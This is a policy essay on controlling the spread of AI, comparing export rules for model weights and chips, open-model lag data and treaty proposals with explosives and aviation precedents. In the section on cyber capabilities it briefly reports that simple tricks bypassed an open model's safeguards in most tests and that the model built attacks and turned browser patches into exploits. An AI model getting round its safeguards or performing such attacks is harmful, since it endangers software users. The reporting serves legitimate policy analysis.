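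The administration had meanwhile imposed a stricter control on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

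The order treated the use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, although customers never received the weights. Because only Anthropic held the weights, it could withdraw the models from every user at once, which nobody could have done with an open-weight model.

### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an international law firm, exporters would need a licence to transfer the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests:

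- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities at the time of export

The compute threshold is the same as the abandoned American one, and it would have no immediate effect. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it and that the largest had used about a fifth of that compute. Four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, so the size test would matter sooner. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and ChinaTalk points out that they could stay just below the limit.

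The ranking test is the hardest to predict. ChinaTalk explains that it could cover overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety or training efficiency, and that the draft doesn't name a body to do the ranking. A fairly weak model might need a licence because it ranked ninth on a list of efficient models.

In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by China's state news agency, Xie and Huang (2026) give the commerce ministry's account of revisions to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The ministry said it wanted to keep tools for automated cyberattacks away from hostile groups while encouraging open-source development. Technology that is already public would be exempt. A company publishing a model would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs without a licence, but installing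 a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

Like the American rule of 2025, the draft would therefore be stricter about giving weights to one foreign company than about releasing them to everyone. That makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse, but more sense as a way to protect commercial secrets and keep the government's bargaining power. ChinaTalk attributes the controls on leading models mainly to those aims. The draft's outright ban on exporting certain systems that generate malicious code is much more clearly meant to prevent proliferation.

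Automatic licensing for open releases also looks much like the compromise that ended the American fight over encryption, which required people who published source code only to notify the government. China could still use the applications to learn what companies plan to release, and could slow approvals later. An analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

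Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the catalogue was only a draft, open for public comment until 15 November. On 22 October an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as proposals in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

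The draft may already have affected what companies publish. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, although earlier Qwen models were among the most downloaded in the world. Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons for this, since customers who can't download a model have to pay the company to use it. ChinaTalk saw an incentive to publish, because a developer that released the weights of a very large model before the rules became final would benefit from the exemption for public technology.

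### Licensing open releases

Supporters of a licence for open releases argue that any action has to come before publication. Afterwards, the developer can no longer block requests or close accounts. Ding and Anderson cite the security firm CrowdStrike, which said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. If the hackers were running their own copies, DeepSeek could not cut them off.

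A licence need not amount to a ban. It could require a period of testing, and few enough developers train very large models that a small office could handle the applications. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model is worth $10 million a month to the public, so a three-month review costs $30 million. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the model has a hidden ability that would cause $5 billion of harm, and the review has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the review prevents an expected

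0.02 × 0.5 × $5 billion = $50 million

of harm and is worth its cost. But if there is also a 60 per cent chance that attackers would find an equally capable open model elsewhere, the benefit falls to 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million, and the review is no longer worthwhile.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether attackers could get similar help elsewhere. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on communications policy, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. It rightly compared open models with the other sources of help available to attackers, but its conclusion is more than two years old, and models have become much better at cyberattacks since then.

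Opponents also worry about competition. Shivam says open weights let a business run a model on its own machines, keep control of its data and adapt the model to its work without depending on one supplier. A licensing system favours large companies with lawyers, and companies that sell access to closed models would gain if officials held back the free alternatives. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, which it promotes. Shivam notes that wider use of them increases demand for its chips.

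Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and dozens of other organisations formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, arguing that security teams need AI systems they can inspect and run themselves. A hospital investigating a break-in, for example, may not want to send its records to an outside company. This is a good reason to keep capable open models available to security teams, but not necessarily a reason to publish every model immediately, since a developer could give those teams access some months before publication.

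The free-speech objection is strongest against a vague or slow system. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections. The judges in Bernstein's case complained about unlimited discretion and the lack of procedural protections, so a safer law would set out precise grounds for refusal, give officials a short deadline and let developers go to court quickly. China's top-ten test would do badly by that standard, because a developer cannot know in advance which ranking will count.

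If governments license releases, they would probably do better to test for particular dangerous abilities than to rely on model size. A licence requirement for every model above 2 trillion parameters would delay many harmless models and miss a smaller one designed for cyberattacks. However, reviewers may fail to find an ability that a determined user later brings out.

Developers can also change a model before publishing it, much as factories add a detection agent to plastic explosive. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good balance of cost and effect but could not remove all the risk.

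In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this approach by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out material that could help someone make biological weapons. The models stayed ignorant of the subject even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, while their general abilities hardly suffered. Filtering held up much better than the safeguards that others had removed for less than $200. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if the user supplied it in the prompt, and the researchers did not test models anywhere near 2 trillion parameters. Filtering may also be harder for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because attackers and good programmers need much of the same knowledge of software.

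## Speed: how long the controls took and how fast AI capability spreads

A licence for publishing a model, or a rule about its training data, helps only if it takes effect before the weights are public. How quickly a government can introduce a control therefore matters as much as what the control requires. One of the older controls took eight weeks to introduce, and another is still unfinished after more than 31 years.

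### From the attack to the rule

Work on the marking treaty moved quickly at first. On 14 June 1989, less than six months after the Lockerbie bombing, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 635, which urged ICAO to intensify its work on marking plastic explosives. Negotiators met in Montreal on 12 February 1991 and finished the text on 1 March.

The treaty came into force on 21 June 1998, nine and a half years after the bombing. Of those 114 months, the Security Council took about six, drafting took another 20, and ratification, the step by which each state formally agrees to be bound, took the remaining 88. The treaty was to take effect on the 60th day after the 35th state joined, so that state must have joined around 22 April 1998. If only the five required producer states had needed to join, marking could have become a treaty duty about three years sooner.

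Old stocks of unmarked explosive lasted much longer. The first members had until June 2001 to deal with civilian stocks, twelve and a half years after Lockerbie, and until June 2013 to deal with loose military and police stocks, more than 24 years after it. ICAO's text also let producer states keep putting unmarked explosive into weapons for three years after joining, and nobody ever had to mark those weapons.

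Passenger screening was far quicker. The FAA's universal searches began eight weeks after hijackers seized Southern Airways Flight 49 on 10 November 1972. But the FAA had set up its hijacking task force early in 1969, four years before the searches began, and it counted 117 attempted or completed hijackings of American airliners between then and the end of 1972. It could move fast at the end because it already had a hijacker profile and metal detectors. Congress did not require screening by law until August 1974, 19 months after the searches began.

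Rules on precursor chemicals took the longest. The United States ordered security rules for ammonium nitrate 13 years after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a rule in 2011, then commissioned a study in August 2016 to help it write an effective one. The resulting National Academies study, published 22 years after the bombing, ranked 28 precursors and called for more analysis, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *IED Precursor Chemical Study Published* (2017).

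The European Union did finish its rules, and the first limits applied from September 2014, nine years after the London bombings of July 2005. It adopted its first regulation in January 2013, 18 months after the Oslo bombing, but London is a fairer starting point because the European Commission had proposed the regulation in 2010, before Oslo. The Union adopted stricter rules in June 2019, and they applied from February 2021.

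### Why eight weeks in one case and decades in another

The FAA could require searches without anyone else's agreement because it regulated every American airline. Passengers already gathered at airports, where staff could search them, and those who objected could avoid the search only by not flying. The marking treaty placed a modest burden on a few factories, but it could not take effect until 35 governments had joined, and most of them had no explosives industry and little reason to hurry. The treaty was slow more because it needed so many governments than because producers resisted it.

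The ammonium nitrate programme failed even though it needed only one government. Farmers and dealers nationwide would have borne its costs every year, while its benefit was preventing an attack that might never have happened. Officials could therefore delay the rule without angering any particular group. This probably explains the failure better than organised opposition does, though lawful users had good reason to object. The EU passed its first rules partly by letting each member state choose between a ban, licences and a register, but had to replace them within seven years.

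Controls adopted quickly can also be dropped quickly. Under ICAO's text, members may not opt out of any duty except the one to accept outside settlement of disputes, and a state that wants to leave must give 180 days' notice. The United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule much faster. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security simply told his enforcement officials not to apply it.

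### How quickly open models catch up

The best closed models have so far stayed ahead of the best open-weight ones. Researchers usually measure the gap as the time between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier date when a closed model first scored as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, using an index designed to compare models over time. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measured this way, the lag shrinks with each strong open release, then grows by one day every day until the next.

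Raschka gives the lag at launch for four other well-known open models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Their average is

(71 + 95 + 130 + 175) ÷ 4 = 118 days, or about four months.

Four chosen examples are weak evidence, but a broader measure supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at three months. The average gap since January was 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

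The lag for any single model is much less certain than the average. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by November 2025, at least five months earlier. But Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, about 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the lag on this index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. The newsletter also criticises such indexes for testing models in simple, standard set-ups rather than with the coding tools that developers train them to use.

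The lag on cyberattacks matters more for nonproliferation than the lag on general ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

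AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It considers the simulated networks the weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they have no active defenders. It also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

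In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) gave a partial answer in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, writing that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. Their example, GLM-5.3, succeeds GLM-5.2 and can build a complete cyberattack without human help. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

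*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 further back. The model was out by 17 September, when an American government centre published an assessment of it, so a six-month lag would put it level with the leading models of mid-March at the latest. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so on Barry's measure GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with it, although the difference is only a few weeks.

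Some people think all these estimates of the lag are too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It concedes that the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open Chinese models through outside companies that may serve a degraded version. Raschka adds that closed developers may reach a score with a private model well before they release a model that does.

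### Twenty-eight lags

At four months each, the time from the Lockerbie bombing to the treaty's start comes to

114 ÷ 4 = 28.5 lags.

The table applies the same sum to the other controls.

| Control | Counted from | In effect | Time taken | Four-month lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US passenger screening | Flight 49, November 1972 | January 1973 | 8 weeks | About half of one |
| Marking treaty | Lockerbie, December 1988 | June 1998 | 9½ years | 28 |
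| EU limits on precursors | London, July 2005 | September 2014 | 9 years | 27 |
| US rules on ammonium nitrate | Oklahoma City, April 1995 | Never | More than 31 years | 94 and rising |
| US rule on remote access to chips | First chip controls, October 2022 | November 2026 | 4 years | 12 |

Suppose governments start work on a treaty on the day a closed model shows a dangerous ability, and the treaty takes as long as the marking treaty did, 114 months. If an open model has the same ability four months later, people will be able to download it for 110 months before the treaty takes effect. If the lag is eight months, as the LessWrong essay argues, they will have 106 months, so the choice of estimate makes little difference.

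How quickly controls take effect depends on the precedent. The Security Council can bind every UN member without waiting for ratifications, as it did with airline booking records in 2017. But even its resolution after Lockerbie, which only urged others to act, came 175 days after the bombing, longer than the average lag of about 120 days.

The controls on AI chips took years to cover rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security released its first rule on 7 October 2022, according to the revision it issued a year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule on renting chips from data centres abroad took effect on 19 November 2026, just over four years after the first. In between, Chinese companies could rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. In May 2025, according to Mondaq, the Bureau warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that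 trains models for Chinese firms was a red flag for military use. A warning is much faster to issue than a rule, but it leaves most of the decision to the seller.

The government spent the four years deciding whether to act rather than writing the rule, while a bill to authorise such controls sat in Congress and departments disagreed. The Bureau issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before comments are collected, and it came into force within days of its release. The FAA did much the same in 1972, with eight weeks of work after four years of half-measures.

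### Where delay does least harm

Supporters of chip controls can reasonably reply that a lag between models reveals little about how fast hardware spreads. A new open model can reach a million users in a day, whereas a data centre takes a year or more to build and fill. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and no chips wore out, a rule on new sales that started today would cover half of all computing power after one year and three quarters after two. Starting late would weaken the controls somewhat, but new chips would soon provide most of the computing power.

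Chip rules also exist already, and changing a rule is quicker than creating one. The November rule covers chips that were installed before it. Data centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, whereas the marking treaty gave armies 15 years. An agency that can tighten its rules this freely can also loosen them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in January 2026 when it stopped presuming that it should refuse sales of certain chips to China.

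Producers need not wait for a treaty. About eight years before the treaty took effect, Czechoslovakia's new government halted Semtex exports until the factory added markers. Congress required American factories to mark their plastic explosives from April 1997, 14 months before the treaty took force. In AI, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 although no law required it to.

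Such restraint lasted with explosives as long as the few producers kept it up, but with AI models it lasts about as long as open models take to catch up, unless their developers hold back too. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues thought the model's head start was already over.

Delay therefore weakens controls on weights the most, and the AI Diffusion Rule is an example. Exporters got four months' notice of most of the rule and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a year's notice of the rest. Four months is short by the standards of trade law, but it is as long as the lag. The rule's control on weights then went unenforced until November 2026, 22 months after the Bureau issued the rule, or more than five times the lag. DeepSeek published R1 in the month the rule came out, but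 the control would not have stopped the release because it exempted open weights.

The lag is still useful to defenders. AISI describes it as a window in which those with access to the best closed models can prepare. Companies and other organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

After a software flaw is found, users stay exposed until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

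## AI nonproliferation proposals judged against the precedents

The United States based its current controls on AI chips and cloud rental on ordinary export law. Several groups want to go much further, with international agencies, legal limits on the size of training runs, and chips that shut themselves off in unauthorized countries. They argue mostly by analogy to nuclear weapons, although many of their proposed measures more closely resemble the rules on explosives and aircraft.

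### What the proposals would do

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang treat great powers and terrorists as separate problems. They expect rival powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them dominance. They consider terrorist groups and small pariah states less predictable, so they want to deny these groups and states the means to build or use dangerous AI.

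Sellers of advanced chips would need licences naming the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to confirm that chips were in the right data centre, and would check that owners had really scrapped old ones. Designers would update the chips' built-in software so that each chip could check its location and disable itself in a forbidden country.

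Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI companies to protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but think it implausible to keep out the strongest governments. They say Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that driving them out would damage the United States. Companies would also screen users' requests and vet researchers who need dangerous knowledge. The strategy sets no compute limit. Its firmest limit is based on capability. Governments would agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

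The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, has a broader aim. It wants to stop everyone, including today's leading companies, from building superintelligence (AI much better than people at all intellectual tasks) until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would begin with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives its limits, counted in the operations that a training run performs:

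- above 10²², developers must report the run and let inspectors monitor it
- above 10²³, nobody may carry out further training of an existing model
- above 10²⁴, nobody may carry out any training

The last limit is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, and a hundredth of the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took four times the limit. They set the limit low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. People could still use existing models.

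Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a monitored site. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, a commentary on an earlier version of the treaty, explains that the number fits the training limits. Suppose the chips work on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. An H100's peak is then about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them manage

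16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

They would reach the monitoring limit in about a week, but would need two years to reach the final ban.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, also proposes an international agency. Those responsible for AI hardware would report their computation to the agency, and signatories would restrict exports of the best hardware to non-signatories. The agency could lower the legal limit on computation as algorithms improved.

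Sastry and colleagues supply much of the argument for all such schemes. But they present a range of possible policies, including an international chip registry and shared control over risky training runs, and disagree among themselves about which are desirable. They would use these controls only against harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, and would leave small-scale computing alone. MIRI's 16-chip threshold is hard to reconcile with that advice.

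MIRI does not expect governments to sign its treaty soon. Its 2026 summary says a crisis or near miss might change their minds, and describes a gradual route that starts with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The older controls all followed attacks or hijackings, so MIRI's account of how governments behave is realistic, but it is less reassuring as a plan. After Lockerbie, states could still mark explosives that had not yet been made, but a treaty prompted by an AI-enabled attack could not recover a model that people had already downloaded.

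### The uranium comparison

Most proposals rely on a comparison between uranium and AI chips, which Sastry and colleagues make carefully. Mining and processing turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment turns into reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for a bomb. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models of varying ability. Both processes are long and expensive, and officials can measure the quality of what goes into them.

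Governments have tracked nuclear material for decades through export controls, serial numbers and visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sastry and colleagues partly credit these measures for the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism. They add that compute may be even easier to control, because each item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company.

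They also explain where the comparison fails. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself, and it gives off no radiation for a border detector to pick up. Most importantly, knowing how a nuclear weapon works has rarely been enough to build one, but a person who downloads a model's weights can skip training. They conclude that governments should act before dangerous weights are widely available.

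Uranium also has so few uses that governments can control it without troubling the public. Inspectors monitor power stations, not the households that use their electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose products, so strict rules on them directly affect laboratories, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Fertiliser is a better precedent for this problem because it also has many ordinary users.

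The proposals nevertheless take their precedents mainly from weapons of mass destruction and arms control. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites fissile material, chemical weapon ingredients, and laboratories that screen DNA orders. MIRI's summary cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, several missile treaties and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, but not the marking treaty or any aviation rule.

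Few writers on AI seem to use explosives or aviation as more than a passing example. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI mentioned chemicals useful for explosives. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, names ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, as one of several better models than the IAEA. ICAO sets the kind of shared technical standards that the commentary recommends. It also administers the marking treaty, which bans a product outright, so choosing ICAO as a model doesn't rule out controls on inputs.

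Scher and colleagues point out that a precedent shows that states can adopt a measure, but doesn't show that the measure will work. By that standard, the marking treaty is good evidence that states will agree to control factories, but only weak evidence that these controls prevent bombings.

### Which parts have a counterpart in the older controls

| Proposed measure | Where it appears | Nearest older control | Main difference |
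|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chip factories | MIRI | Marking at the explosives factory | Officials must keep track of the chips after they leave |
| Registering chips already sold | MIRI | Duty to use up, mark or destroy old explosives | Treaty covers groups of as few as 17 chips |
| Licences and reports of resales | *Superintelligence Strategy* | EU licences for precursor chemicals | Buyers are mostly companies placing large orders |
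| Chips that disable themselves | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Detection agent | Marked explosive still works |
| Limits on training compute | MIRI, *Keep the Future Human* | Limits on the strength of chemicals sold to the public | The same compute achieves more each year |
| Screening users and requests | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Airport checkpoint | Works only while the model stays on the company's servers |
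| Ban on publishing some weights | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Law on bomb-making instructions | That law requires criminal intent or knowledge |
| Limits on AI research | MIRI | None | Nuclear secrecy is the closest match |

The limits on training compute look like the European rule that lets anyone buy a weak chemical but restricts the strong version. The chemical in the bottle doesn't get stronger over time, although the IRA did learn, after about 19 years, to make better use of weaker fertiliser. AI developers learn much faster. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. Work that takes 16 H100s today would then take

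16 ÷ 3³ = 0.6 of an H100 after three years, and 16 ÷ 3⁴ = 0.2 after four.

MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so a limit that now covers a university cluster would have to cover some home computers within about four years. Scher and colleagues don't want to monitor home computers, and doubt that anyone could. For this reason, they propose restricting research, including research into more efficient training and better chips, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

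The explosives record gives better support to MIRI's insistence on finding chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total, in answer to people who say new chips will soon outnumber the old ones. Libya's case supports their argument, because later export limits could not reach its old stores of Semtex.

Finding the chips would be very hard. Sixteen H100s with their equipment draw only about 20 kilowatts, and by Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips were smuggled into China in two years to make 29,000 groups that size. One such group would need two years to reach the banned amount of training compute, so missing it would matter little. But a hidden site with 1,000 chips running at the same speed would get there in 12 days while using about as much power as an ordinary factory. Scher and colleagues plan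 to combine supply-chain records, whistleblower reports, electricity data and short-notice inspections, but none of these has yet uncovered most chip smuggling.

The marking treaty is a better model for keeping limits up to date than MIRI acknowledges in its summary. MIRI's proposed treaty has a technical body similar to the explosives commission. In an emergency, the body's director could change a training threshold for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval, whereas an uncontested change to the explosives annex takes about a year. AI changes quickly enough to need the faster procedure, though it gives one official considerable power over an industry.

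Both treaties also use trade to encourage countries to join. The marking treaty closes member states' markets to outsiders' unmarked explosives, and MIRI's plan would stop outsiders from buying AI chips or the machines that make them. *Article VI*, from If Anyone Builds It, recommends stricter limits on the machines because a country that built a chip industry and then withdrew could keep making chips for years, while chips last only a few years.

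MIRI's proposal would let members impose sanctions on a country that was trying to build superintelligence and, if everything else failed, attack the site with cyber or military weapons. The marking treaty has no comparable provisions, and its members may even refuse outside settlement of their disputes.

### Different adversaries

Explosives and aviation security controls were meant to stop small groups that needed small amounts of material, whereas chip controls are meant to stop companies and governments that need thousands of processors. Chip controls do little to stop someone who only needs to run a trained model on a few rented chips or a laptop.

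This is a problem for *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes chip controls mainly to limit terrorists and pariah states. A pariah state would need many chips if it wanted to train its own model or run thousands of copies, but a terrorist group would not. The paper gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin with limited expertise and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It warns that AI could give the next such group expert guidance, but answering one group's questions takes very little compute. The paper's proposals to screen users and ban the publication of dangerous weights would do far more against that threat than its chip licences.

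Scher and colleagues say governments must act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model exists, officials would have to control everyday use as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains.

Supporters of chip controls can reasonably reply that terrorists can only use models somebody else has trained, so limiting who can train the most capable models limits what can later reach terrorists. The history of Semtex supports this. If Czechoslovakia had refused to supply Libya in the 1970s, a good deal of the explosive would not have reached the IRA.

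The earlier arithmetic on leaks applies to developers as well as to holders of one model's weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that each developer able to train a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance each year of publishing the weights or losing them to thieves. If chip controls cut the number of these developers from ten to three, the chance of at least one release in a year falls from 65 to 27 per cent. The improvement shrinks with time, because the three developers would still have a 61 per cent chance of at least one release in three years.

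The example assumes that every developer is equally likely to release its weights, but several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. American chip controls therefore restrain some of the developers most likely to publish their weights, but they don't stop American companies from doing so. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the threshold for their proposed ban. MIRI's limits fit the argument better because they would bind every developer in the member countries.

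Recent experience also suggests that chip controls delay the spread of AI abilities more than they prevent it. Open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, more than three years after the first American chip rules, though nobody knows what the lag would have been without those rules. Sastry and colleagues themselves think compute controls may determine when and to whom an ability spreads, but not whether it spreads.

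### Objections and replies

AI Frontiers gives three reasons why the nuclear framework fits AI poorly. First, AI has many uses, most of them commercial, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Second, nobody can withhold an ingredient of AI the way governments withhold enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips, China can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually.

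AI has many uses, which weakens the comparison with uranium more than the comparison with explosives and aviation, because governments have controlled fertiliser and air travel through exemptions, size limits and checks at particular places. These precedents suggest that a control on AI must leave most users alone, which favours a rule on large data centres over one that begins at 17 chips.

The point about withholding an ingredient is more convincing about the future than about the present. Sastry and colleagues can fairly answer that a single company still makes the machines for the most advanced chips, a position no nuclear supplier holds. But AI Frontiers is probably right that this concentration is temporary. Its view that export controls give a country time before others catch up is close to what supporters say. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls nonproliferation a way to gain time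 to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, and Sastry and colleagues hope society will use the time to build defences.

MIRI's case depends mainly on whether AI's value grows only by degrees. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that beats people at every task. Such surveys record opinions, not measured frequencies. Still, a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify far heavier controls than governments placed on fertiliser, though someone who puts the chance at one in a million would reasonably reject the whole treaty.

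Chatham House, the London think tank, objects to relying on chip controls alone. It recommends adding limits on training compute, rules on which questions people may put to a running model and at what scale, and checks on who rents computing power. Evading all of these at once would be harder than evading one, and airports have several layers of security for the same reason. Chatham House warns that there will be gaps between countries unless allies run the layers together, and that US policy keeps changing. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* supports part of this. It compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international rules on companies that supply computing power, but lower or mixed benefits from international rules on distributing chips.

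Chatham House also wants allied countries to build their own AI infrastructure, so that no single country controls every layer. That would protect them from abrupt changes in American policy, but it is in some tension with Chatham House's other advice, because more suppliers would make a shared control harder to maintain.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to nonproliferation as a general approach. They argue that governments cannot enforce it for long, because the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that trying to enforce it would concentrate AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning defences that work whatever tools an attacker has. Against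 fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely more on mail filters and secure browsers than on training models not to write them.

Aviation security gives some support to the argument for strengthening defences. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States kept searching passengers but also made airlines fit stronger cockpit doors, which help even when a search fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that some technologies favour the attacker too heavily for defences to keep up. A new virus can spread long before anyone has a vaccine, and the operators of power grids and water systems may leave known software flaws open for years. The paper would restrict only technologies that favour the attacker and could cause a catastrophe, and let those that favour the defender spread freely. Most software falls somewhere between these two groups, and the recent test in which an open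 model turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks suggests that even frequently updated programs are dangerously exposed until users install the fixes.

Another objection is that strict controls would give too much power to whoever runs them. MIRI's plan calls for tracking chips, monitoring training and watching the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to advance the technology. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority and shared international control as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument depends on superintelligence being near. If it is decades away, people would be put under surveillance now to guard against a distant danger.

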